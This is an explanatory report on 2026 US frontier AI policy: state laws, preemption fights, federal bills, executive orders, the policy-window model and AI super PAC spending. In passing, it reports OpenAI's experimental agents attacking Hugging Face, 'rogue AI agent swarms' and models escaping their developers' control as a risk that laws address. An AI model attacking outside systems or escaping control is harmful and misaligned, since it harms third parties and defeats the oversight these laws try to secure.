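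Illinois's SB 315 built on the provisions that had survived in the other two states. Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech sponsored it, the Secure AI Project helped shape it, and Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that the House passed it unanimously and only five senators voted against it. BillTrack50 dates the bill's introduction to January 2025, but the Senate didn't send it to the House until May 21, 2026. It had passed both chambers by May 29, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6.

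Copying tested language saves time and gives opponents fewer new provisions to attack. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the same four measures, including published safety frameworks and risk assessments, recur in American state bills and in rules abroad. SB 315 covers only frontier developers, but Didech had also introduced a broader bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which would have required child-protection plans from large chatbot providers.

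It also brought back the annual audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor with technical expertise in frontier AI safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

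Under the law, private auditors only check whether a company has met the legal requirements, including following its own framework. They don't judge whether its models are safe. TechNet still objected that the auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project called the law a huge step forward, but pointed out that a company could follow its framework fully and still release something dangerous.

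| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | One, when a developer first becomes large enough, according to Dougherty | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
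| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 |

The law firm Latham & Watkins disagrees with Dougherty about New York. Its *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds nothing comparable to the Illinois audit in either of the other states.

The audit requirement became law 21 months after Newsom's veto, which is quick for legislation. But companies don't have to hire auditors until January 2028, more than three years after the veto. If Daniel Kokotajlo's timeline is right, the first audits will probably come too late for the most important decisions, but if Toby Ord's is right, they will be early.

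### Preemption

A company that dislikes state AI laws can lobby in every state capital, or it can ask Congress to override them all at once. The second approach, called preemption, is efficient because a single clause can undo several years of work by state advocates. Its supporters also make a serious argument that conflicting state rules could be costly, since companies develop a model in one state and release it nationwide, and that people's protection from catastrophe shouldn't depend on where they live.

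The three state laws are so similar that they have weakened the argument about conflicting rules. Legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes their laws as a de facto national standard. Illinois also lets a company comply by following a federal law, if that law is at least as strict on incident reports and audits. This avoids duplication and lets the state keep its own rules.

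In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to ban state AI laws for ten years as part of the president's budget bill. Amodei objected and argued for a national transparency standard, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. The ban would have taken away the states' rules without replacing them with federal ones, so legislators worried about AI had no reason to support it.

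In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with AI laws the administration considered onerous. But a president can't repeal a state law by order, so lasting preemption still depended on Congress.

Representative Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to co-sponsor a preemption bill before he persuaded Lori Trahan, according to the Institute for Law & AI (2026). Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had moved her. Their June 2026 draft offered Democrats binding safety rules for frontier developers in exchange for the three years of preemption it gave Republicans.

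Neither party's leaders liked the trade. Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) reports that the House Democrats' commission on AI rejected the draft in its current form, while the Republican majority leader, Steve Scalise, wanted broader preemption. Another Republican, Chip Roy, called any federal preemption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

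Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the bill and introduced it on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The preemption no longer expires after three years, but it covers less. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development in general. The new text would override state rules for developers on three subjects related to catastrophic risk: disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the preemption targets.

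States could still enforce general consumer law, protect children and set conditions for their own AI purchases. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive, since they fall under none of the three subjects. The main rule in California's SB 27, which would make companies wait before using a new model for research, would arguably survive too, although a court might strike down its independent checks. The clause also prohibits only "new substantive obligations", and lawyers could argue for years about whether a duty already in state law is new.

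Outsiders also supplied text for preemption. Ball, a policy analyst, drafted a statute that would set national rules for developers and leave states their general consumer, civil rights, contract and criminal law. The FRONTIER Act divides federal and state power similarly, but its drafters may not have used Ball's version, because phrases like these circulate widely.

In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz negotiated a separate bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. In September, sources for *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) thought the bill was the only one on AI safety with a chance of passing before 2027.

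By early December, Congress had not passed any preemption, and the three state laws stood. Bills that haven't passed expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The incoming Democratic majorities will probably demand more in return for preemption, since some Democrats had rejected proposals they thought would weaken the state laws.

### Three proposals for a federal law

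Three texts from 2026 show what the two sides might trade: the FRONTIER Act, a letter that 20 organisations sent to the Senate on September 16 during a surge of attention to AI risk, and a draft bill that Anthropic showed privately to members of Congress. Politico obtained the draft bill in October, and the description here comes from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

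| | FRONTIER Act | Coalition letter | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standards? | Companies write frameworks that must meet the Commerce Department's minimum requirements | The government | Companies write their own frameworks |
| Who audits? | Independent auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest companies | Independent evaluators | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |
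| When can the government block a release? | When the Commerce Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Not specified | When a federal judge orders it because of an imminent risk |
| What happens to state law? | Overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | States can go further | Overrides some laws on the same three subjects |

The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), lists minimum demands. Its signatories range from Public Citizen and Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies, and include two of SB 53's sponsors, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Such a varied coalition can agree on a few broad principles more easily than on the text of a statute. The disadvantage is that the letter calls for "enforceable" standards without specifying which agency should write them or what happens to a model that fails.

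The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Developers would count as "large" if, over the past three years, they had spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million. Large developers would need an annual audit. The wording of this requirement closely follows Illinois's, including the rule on paying the auditor.

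Companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions were adequate, the step beyond compliance that Wisor wanted. The verifier would report at least every six months, and any finding of imminent danger would have to reach the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

But the test for adequacy is permissive. A model passes if its expected benefits exceed the expected harm from catastrophes. Suppose a hypothetical model would bring $100 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster. The expected harm would be $50 billion, so the model would pass, even though much of the benefit could go to the company and its customers while everyone would bear the harm from a disaster.

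To stop a model, the Commerce Secretary would first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too immediate. It could ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. These orders could also restrict training and internal use, so the government could act before a release. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

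Anthropic's draft has a similar trigger, an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. But the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to issue the order.

Both bills would also stop other federal officials from blocking a model because of such a risk. In June, the administration had effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*. Politico reported that officials settled the restrictions on Anthropic in a rushed series of phone calls. Companies want protection from decisions like that, and so might anyone who fears that a president could use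 safety powers to punish a disfavoured company.

The FRONTIER Act would meet some of the coalition's demands by making audits mandatory and having the government set at least minimum requirements. But it wouldn't generally require an independent evaluation before each release, and it doesn't meet the coalition's condition on state law. The signatories would have to decide whether federal emergency powers and licensed verifiers are worth losing states' right to pass stricter audit laws. The answer depends partly on whether dangerous models arrive within two years, which would make emergency powers more valuable, or in 15, which would make it more valuable to keep 50 state legislatures free to improve the rules.

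### Companies that help write the rules

Companies that draft their own regulations may make them too weak, or harder for rivals to meet. When Anthropic published the framework behind its bill in June, Axios predicted new accusations that the company wanted to lock in its dominance (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). OpenAI also published a blueprint for a federal law two days before the Trahan and Obernolte draft came out, and Sam Altman met congressional leaders that week (Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

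The texts contain some evidence of weakening. Anthropic's framework (2026) would give companies 15 days to report a critical incident, while New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act allow 72 hours. It also counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured. Illinois's law has the same limit, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't. The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's experimental agents would probably not have counted as a critical incident of this kind under Anthropic's wording, since there is no report that anyone was hurt.

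Anthropic's draft bill also seems weaker than its framework. In June, the company suggested that an agency might act against models that posed a "significant" risk of catastrophe, or stop further releases by a company that had skipped a proper evaluation. By October, the draft required the risk to be imminent. It also required the government to go to court, which the framework had listed as one of several possible safeguards against government overreach. Anthropic had said that Congress shouldn't preempt state law unless the federal law was at least as strong as the framework. A company spokesperson said that the bill represents the framework's proposals, but a critic could reasonably argue that it doesn't meet that condition.

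Other parts of the framework are stricter than existing law, which suggests that the company proposing it didn't only want easy rules. It covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators would publish their own view of how dangerous a company's models are, which Illinois's auditors don't have to do. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue.

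There is less evidence that the rules burden rivals. All three state laws reserve their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act may even be too lenient on newcomers. A startup that had spent $5 billion on a frontier model but hadn't sold anything would have to report incidents, but it wouldn't need a safety framework or an audit. Anthropic's framework, which applies to companies with high revenue or high spending, would cover that startup. That would burden a possible competitor, but it also makes sense for safety, since a model can be dangerous before it earns revenue.

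SB 53 gives established companies a subtler advantage. Anthropic noted that it already published safety policies and test results, that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft did similar things, and that the law would now hold every covered company to this standard. Companies that already follow these practices have to change little under such a law, and it keeps competitors from gaining an advantage by doing less. The public still benefits, because a company can no longer quietly drop the practices when competition gets tougher.

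Defenders of company involvement say the companies know things that legislative staff don't. The framework supports them in places. For example, it warns that companies will look for lenient evaluators, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. But such advice is of limited use if it doesn't make it into the bill, and Politico's account of the draft mentions no random assignment. It says that companies may pay their evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results.

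The other defence is that a supportive company can split the industry's opposition. This fits what happened in Illinois, where the two leading developers supported SB 315, TechNet objected to the audits, and the bill passed almost unanimously with the audits intact. The audits made SB 315 stricter than SB 53, which no other large AI company supported when Anthropic endorsed it. But the two developers may have found the audits easy to accept because auditors would only check compliance. OpenAI also told Illinois senators that matching state laws could help create a national direction, so it may have seen the bill as a route to the uniform rules it wanted from Congress.

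Relying on a company's support also gives that company bargaining power. In late October, Newsquawk (2026) relayed a Punchbowl report that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had been close to proposing their bill when disagreements with Anthropic put the deal on hold. Safety groups and Senator Maria Cantwell had been pressing for a larger government role in reviewing models. The delay's effect on safety depends on whether Anthropic was holding out for stronger or weaker rules.

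## Acting when an event opens a policy window

A policy window is a short period when attention, available proposals and political will coincide, making change possible. One opened on September 8, 2026, when a researcher who had just left Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone. The FRONTIER Act had been public for almost seven weeks at that point, and within three days of the warning, dozens of members of Congress were calling for urgent action.

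The term comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, whose book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) drew on 247 interviews with people working on US health and transport policy. Kingdon wanted to know why officials suddenly take up a subject after ignoring it for years. He concluded that three "streams" run mostly separately:

- Problems: officials notice a problem when a statistic gets worse, a programme visibly fails or a disaster happens.
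- Proposals: specialists in and around government draft, criticise and recombine ideas for years. The ideas that survive are workable, affordable and acceptable to the people who would have to vote for them.
- Politics: elections, new administrations, the public mood and organised interests affect what leaders are willing to do.

Policy changes when someone joins the streams of problems, proposals and politics, often by attaching a proposal they already favoured to a problem that has just become prominent. Some windows open on schedule, such as when a law is about to expire, and others open unexpectedly. Windows close when officials feel they have dealt with the problem or have tried and failed, when the event drops out of the news, when a key person leaves office, or when nobody has a usable proposal.

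An advocate who accepts this model should write the text before the event, get to know the staff who would receive it, and expect to have only weeks to act. Much of the preparation will be wasted, because the event may never come or may draw attention to another problem.

The main criticism of the model is that windows are much easier to recognise afterwards than at the time. A historian can say that the politics were ready if a bill passed and that they weren't if it failed, so no outcome counts against the theory. On September 10, 2026, for example, Gold reported for Semafor that a bipartisan Senate bill was gaining momentum. A day later, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, expected "a rocky road ahead". By September 16, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, considered the window before the midterms "essentially shut". These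 reporters were talking to the negotiators, and most advocacy groups would have known less.

The model is more useful to an advocate who decides beforehand what an open window would look like. When an event occurs, the advocate can then check whether there is finished text, whether someone with the power to schedule a vote will do so, and whether enough working days are left to hold it.

### From Claude Mythos to an executive order

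In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. By May 21, the White House had an executive order ready for the president to sign and had invited AI executives to the Oval Office. It cancelled the ceremony after an overnight pressure campaign by tech figures including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" to the US lead over China.

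He signed a revised version twelve days later, on June 2, as Executive Order 14409. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

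Agencies also have 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the two can choose those partners together. The public might get the model later still. Under other sections, the Treasury must form a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, and the attorney general must prioritise prosecuting people who hack with AI. The order specifies that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or permit for new models.

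The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Lennett found the ban on mandatory licensing in both versions, so the companies' allies didn't need the delay to get it. Outsiders seldom see versions from both before and after a lobbying campaign, and these are fairly strong evidence that the campaign reduced the government's maximum access by 60 days. The campaign may not have been the only cause, since Akin attributes the postponement to discussions inside the administration.

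The order doesn't name Mythos, and the timing alone can't prove that the announcement caused it. But nearly everything in the order concerns hacking, the problem Mythos had made prominent. The president could act without Congress and give the work to agencies already responsible for cybersecurity, which helps explain how the order came to be signed about two months after the announcement. The draft's opponents had also prepared well, in Kingdon's sense, because they knew the president well enough to stop a signing overnight.

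People disagreed immediately about what the order would do. Senator Bernie Sanders said it was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called its voluntarism a "fiction" and said the order would give officials more ways to control AI. Thierer's prediction has held up better. Officials restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models the same month, and by December *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described the administration's approach as, in effect, approval before release.

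### Before the resignation

Congress had been working on AI throughout the summer. On July 21, the House and Senate had only 33 shared working days left in the year, according to *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026). The day before, Trump had reportedly met Senate Republicans who were trying to pass a package of AI measures that included a children's online safety bill.

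Also in July, OpenAI's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face. On July 30, Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar said that she and the Republican majority leader, John Thune, would advance a bill on AI risks "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*). On August 24, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, was pressing for the FRONTIER Act to have a September markup, the committee session in which members amend a bill and vote on it. He wanted to add rules on containing AI models in response to the Hugging Face attack (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

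An advocate could therefore have known by late August that September would be busy, and that the House would soon leave to campaign.

### September 8 to 29

Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic after only four months, giving up his equity, to warn the public. On September 8, he posted on X that "the people building AI earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two current Anthropic employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, said much the same, as Solender reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). Their support probably helped, because it's easy to dismiss one person who left after four months. Some legislators still dismissed him. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make extreme predictions usually lose credibility.

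By September 14, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). But the House was due to meet for only four more days before the election. Some House Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay the recess until AI safeguards had passed, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Johnson wouldn't schedule anything. On September 13, he warned against smothering American innovation, and two days later he said the companies could "self-police".

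Trump went further on September 14, when he posted that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "hoax" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Republican Senator Thom Tillis, who was retiring, objected to the word "hoax", though he still wanted regulation to start with the industry, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

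On September 15, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to create a federal testing programme for advanced AI. In their letter, they cited "recent incidents of rogue AI agent swarms" and argued that industry-led evaluations weren't enough (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But Thune wasn't sure that even his own bill would make any progress. His deputy, John Barrasso, saw nothing that was going to get a vote, and several Republican senators told Roll Call that their policy lunch that day hadn't covered AI regulation in any depth.

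The next day, the Republican senator John Kennedy planned to request unanimous consent for a bill requiring AI "kill switches" controlled by the companies. A bill can pass the Senate this way without a recorded vote, but a single objection blocks the request. Kennedy thought a fuller AI bill would be "impossible" before the midterms. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on Kennedy's bill, Hawley's bill or the superintelligence ban that Sanders wanted.

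By September 23, Thune was saying that the threats were real and that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). Six days later, Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, said the talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

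| Proposal in early September | What its supporters had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Full text and sponsors from both parties | A committee vote, and wider agreement on overriding state laws |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's testing programme | Full text and sponsors from both parties | Senate leaders willing to hold a vote |
| Kill-switch bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | Full text and sponsors from both parties | A Speaker willing to schedule it |
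| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune's bill | The Senate majority leader and the Commerce Committee chair | Agreed text |

No leader was willing to schedule the bills that had finished text, and the senators who could have scheduled a vote hadn't agreed on the text of their own bill. Kingdon's advice to draft early would have helped most with Thune and Klobuchar's bill, the one that Gold's sources thought could pass. Their aides told Roll Call that it built on a bill the two had got through committee in the previous Congress.

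### The White House acts, and Congress doesn't

Trump changed course within about two weeks of the "hoax" post. On September 29, the day the Senate talks stalled publicly, he signed a voluntary safety accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The accord had no deadlines at first and still has no penalties.

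On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump said it would consult public interest groups, consumers and religious organisations as well as AI companies (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). This gave groups without White House contacts a possible way to reach the task force. By October 16, it had started work with a 120-day deadline and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

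On December 3, the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Each company is to hire an outside safety auditor by December 31. Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Illinois's annual audits don't start until January 2028, so companies that keep this promise will have auditors about a year sooner. But the companies could drop their agreement with the White House, whereas Illinois can fine a company that refuses to be audited.

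The senators kept negotiating. In early October, Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. In the dispute that put Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune's bill on hold later that month, Anthropic wanted a stronger rule requiring developers to disclose risks publicly, but objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions, according to Newsquawk. Safety advocates had already criticized the company because they thought its leaked draft bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and on October 20 it had promised to revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

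By December 4, Congress had enacted no law on frontier AI safety. Since April, the federal government had produced only an executive order with a voluntary framework, a task force, and an accord without penalties. The three state laws on frontier developers all predated September. State attorneys general, who could sue under existing law, had moved faster.

### How much did the resignation change?

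The resignation clearly got attention. Solender wrote that Coxon had started a frenzy in Congress, and the people Gold interviewed said the resignation had jolted legislators into paying attention. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, relays a claim from the same reporting that the resignation largely motivated the Senate bill.

The resignation can't be why the bill exists, because Klobuchar had promised it on July 30, nearly six weeks before Coxon's post, and a predecessor dates from the previous Congress. It may have hurried the senators or made them willing to include stronger safety rules, but people outside the talks can't compare the bill's text before and after the resignation, as they can with the executive order.

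The other proposals depended on it even less. Hawley and Blumenthal based their letter on the attacks by AI agents, as Subramanyam had when he asked for containment rules in August. This makes sense because legislators need votes from colleagues, and a proposal is easier to defend in committee if it responds to an attack on a real website than if it relies on a researcher's prediction about the end of the decade.

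Legislators did much less about AI in the weeks between the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's post than in the week after the post, which suggests that the incidents alone would not have produced the same reaction. But Congress was in recess for most of August, so some of the September activity would probably have happened anyway when members returned. Warnings from other employees at Anthropic and OpenAI, and Amodei's call that month for companies to slow down, make it even harder to isolate Coxon's effect.

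Coxon's influence on the White House is harder to judge. Trump called the danger a hoax six days after Coxon's post, then signed an accord about it 15 days later. In between, he heard from company leaders and Senate Republicans, and his officials had been restricting individual models since June. Some agreement was plausible without the resignation, though perhaps not that month.

Coxon most likely greatly increased the number of members who wanted to do something, but had little effect on what they could vote on. His counterfactual impact on federal law was zero as of early December. It could still become large if members who took up the subject in September pass something in 2027.

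### The risk of a hasty law and the risk of none

The USA PATRIOT Act is one good example for people who distrust laws written in a panic. President George W. Bush signed it 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Americans argued for two decades about the surveillance it allowed. Congress gave 16 of its provisions an expiry date to guard against mistakes, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. An expiry date forces legislators to look at a law again, but they may just renew it.

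Solender's history suggests instead that advocates who wait for calm may wait indefinitely. In his account, Congress mostly passes large bipartisan laws after crises. He lists three from 2021 and 2022, after the pandemic and the January 6 attack on the Capitol: a $1.2 trillion infrastructure law, a $280 billion law for semiconductors and research, and the first major gun safety law in decades.

The dates of those laws also suggest that policy windows can stay open longer than advocates fear. The House approved the infrastructure bill ten months after January 6, and the semiconductor bill more than eight months after that. The gun law passed more quickly, a month after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. But these are three successes picked in hindsight, and it's arguable whether the Capitol attack had much to do with the infrastructure bill.

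In September 2026, a hasty law was less of a danger than the word "panic" suggests, because the main bills hadn't been written in haste. The FRONTIER Act had been through a public draft, a request for comments and a rewrite before Coxon posted anything. If Congress had passed it that month, alarm would have been the reason it passed but would have shaped very little of its text. The worry better fits measures that could pass quickly because they required little, such as Kennedy's kill switch. A law like that might have let members feel they had dealt with the problem, which is one way Kingdon's policy windows close.

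Waiting has so far produced tougher bills. By December 4, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious ones: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models and, unlike the July version of the FRONTIER Act, none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues consider this a remarkable shift in three months. Attention didn't fade in the autumn, partly because there was an election and the cyberattacks continued.

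But a stronger bill isn't necessarily closer to becoming law. Obernolte isn't formally a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says they are still talking. Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has Republican support, from one representative. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if it were signed in January 2027, they wouldn't apply until the middle of 2028. Someone who expects AI R&D to be fully automated in 2027 should have preferred a weaker bill in September, while someone who expects that in 2038 can reasonably be glad the weaker bill didn't pass.

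An advocate can avoid some of this choice by dividing the text. Emergency powers can start at once, as they nearly would under the SAFE AI Act, while an agency takes longer to set the technical standards. That leaves fewer details to settle in a hurry, but it gives the agency a lot of discretion.

### The Congress that meets in January 2027

Democrats will control both chambers from January, and in September many of them were already describing AI as work for 2027. WilmerHale expects a dramatic increase in legislative activity and hearings. The companies that signed the September accord could therefore have to explain under oath how they kept it. WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

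Members are also discussing who should handle AI. Lieu and Senator Ruben Gallego have each proposed a select committee, a temporary panel for one issue. When Solender reported on this in September, the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, hadn't decided whether to pursue it, and some members feared it would clash with existing committees. The anonymous Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong liked the proposal because their own staff wouldn't have to learn so much about AI. A select committee would reduce the number of people advocates need to brief, but it would also leave fewer offices with their own knowledge of AI.

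Senator Elissa Slotkin has suggested a permanent version modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Congress created that committee in 1946 and, unusually for a joint committee, it could send bills to both chambers. Representatives George Whitesides, Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran are launching a House caucus on AI safety and innovation. A caucus has no power over bills and cannot issue subpoenas, but Moran is a Republican, and a bill's sponsors will need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate or to override a veto.

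Public opinion won't settle much of this. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. A majority that large includes people who would disagree about any actual bill. The same article quotes Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative, who doubts that Congress "will ever bite the hand that feeds it", because tech companies fund its members' campaigns.

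The task force's 120 days should run out around mid-February, about six weeks after the new Congress convenes. A sponsor who has a finished bill and a willing committee chair by then could schedule a hearing on whatever the task force has produced, without waiting for another resignation or attack.

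## Spending on elections

Unlike briefings and draft bills, which are aimed at people already in office, election spending is meant to change who holds office. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections (Sataua 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

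Election spending can help elect an ally or defeat an opponent. It can also deter other politicians, who may see a colleague lose and decide that an AI bill isn't worth the trouble. One House race decides only one of 435 votes, so a donor hoping for a large effect is mostly relying on deterrence. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a tech trade group, told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that one side wants politicians to know it will target them if they push for regulation without the industry's input, and the other wants them to know it will support them.

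### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to Sataua. The group supports Democrats through a super PAC called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission. Its stated goal is a federal AI policy instead of separate rules in each state (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

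Leading the Future's filings don't always show who does the work. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites a finding that the network paid more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group complained to the Federal Election Commission that this hides the real contractors. Leading the Future says its tactics are legal, and the commission has too few members to act on the complaint.

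Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Its central organisation is Public First Action, a nonprofit founded by former members of Congress Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat. Its super PACs include Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. When Anthropic (2026) announced its first donation to the group, it listed the group's priorities, including transparency about AI models, export controls on chips, and opposition to preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards.

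Anthropic gave the nonprofit Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) states that neither gift can be used to influence the election of any candidate. But this restriction probably has less effect than it seems to, because if Anthropic's money pays for public education, more of the other donors' money is free for elections. By the end of June, the nonprofit had raised more than $80 million, only $20 million of it from Anthropic (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). It gave nearly $10 million to a super PAC that spent on a House primary in New York (Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026)). Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC, which can spend it on campaigns (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million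 to AI regulation super PAC* (2026)).

The two networks disagree less than their advertising suggests. In *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), both told CNBC that they support some guardrails. Carson even called preemption "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Congress passes a comprehensive law. The networks mainly disagree about how strong a federal law must be before it may override state laws.

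### The crypto industry's example

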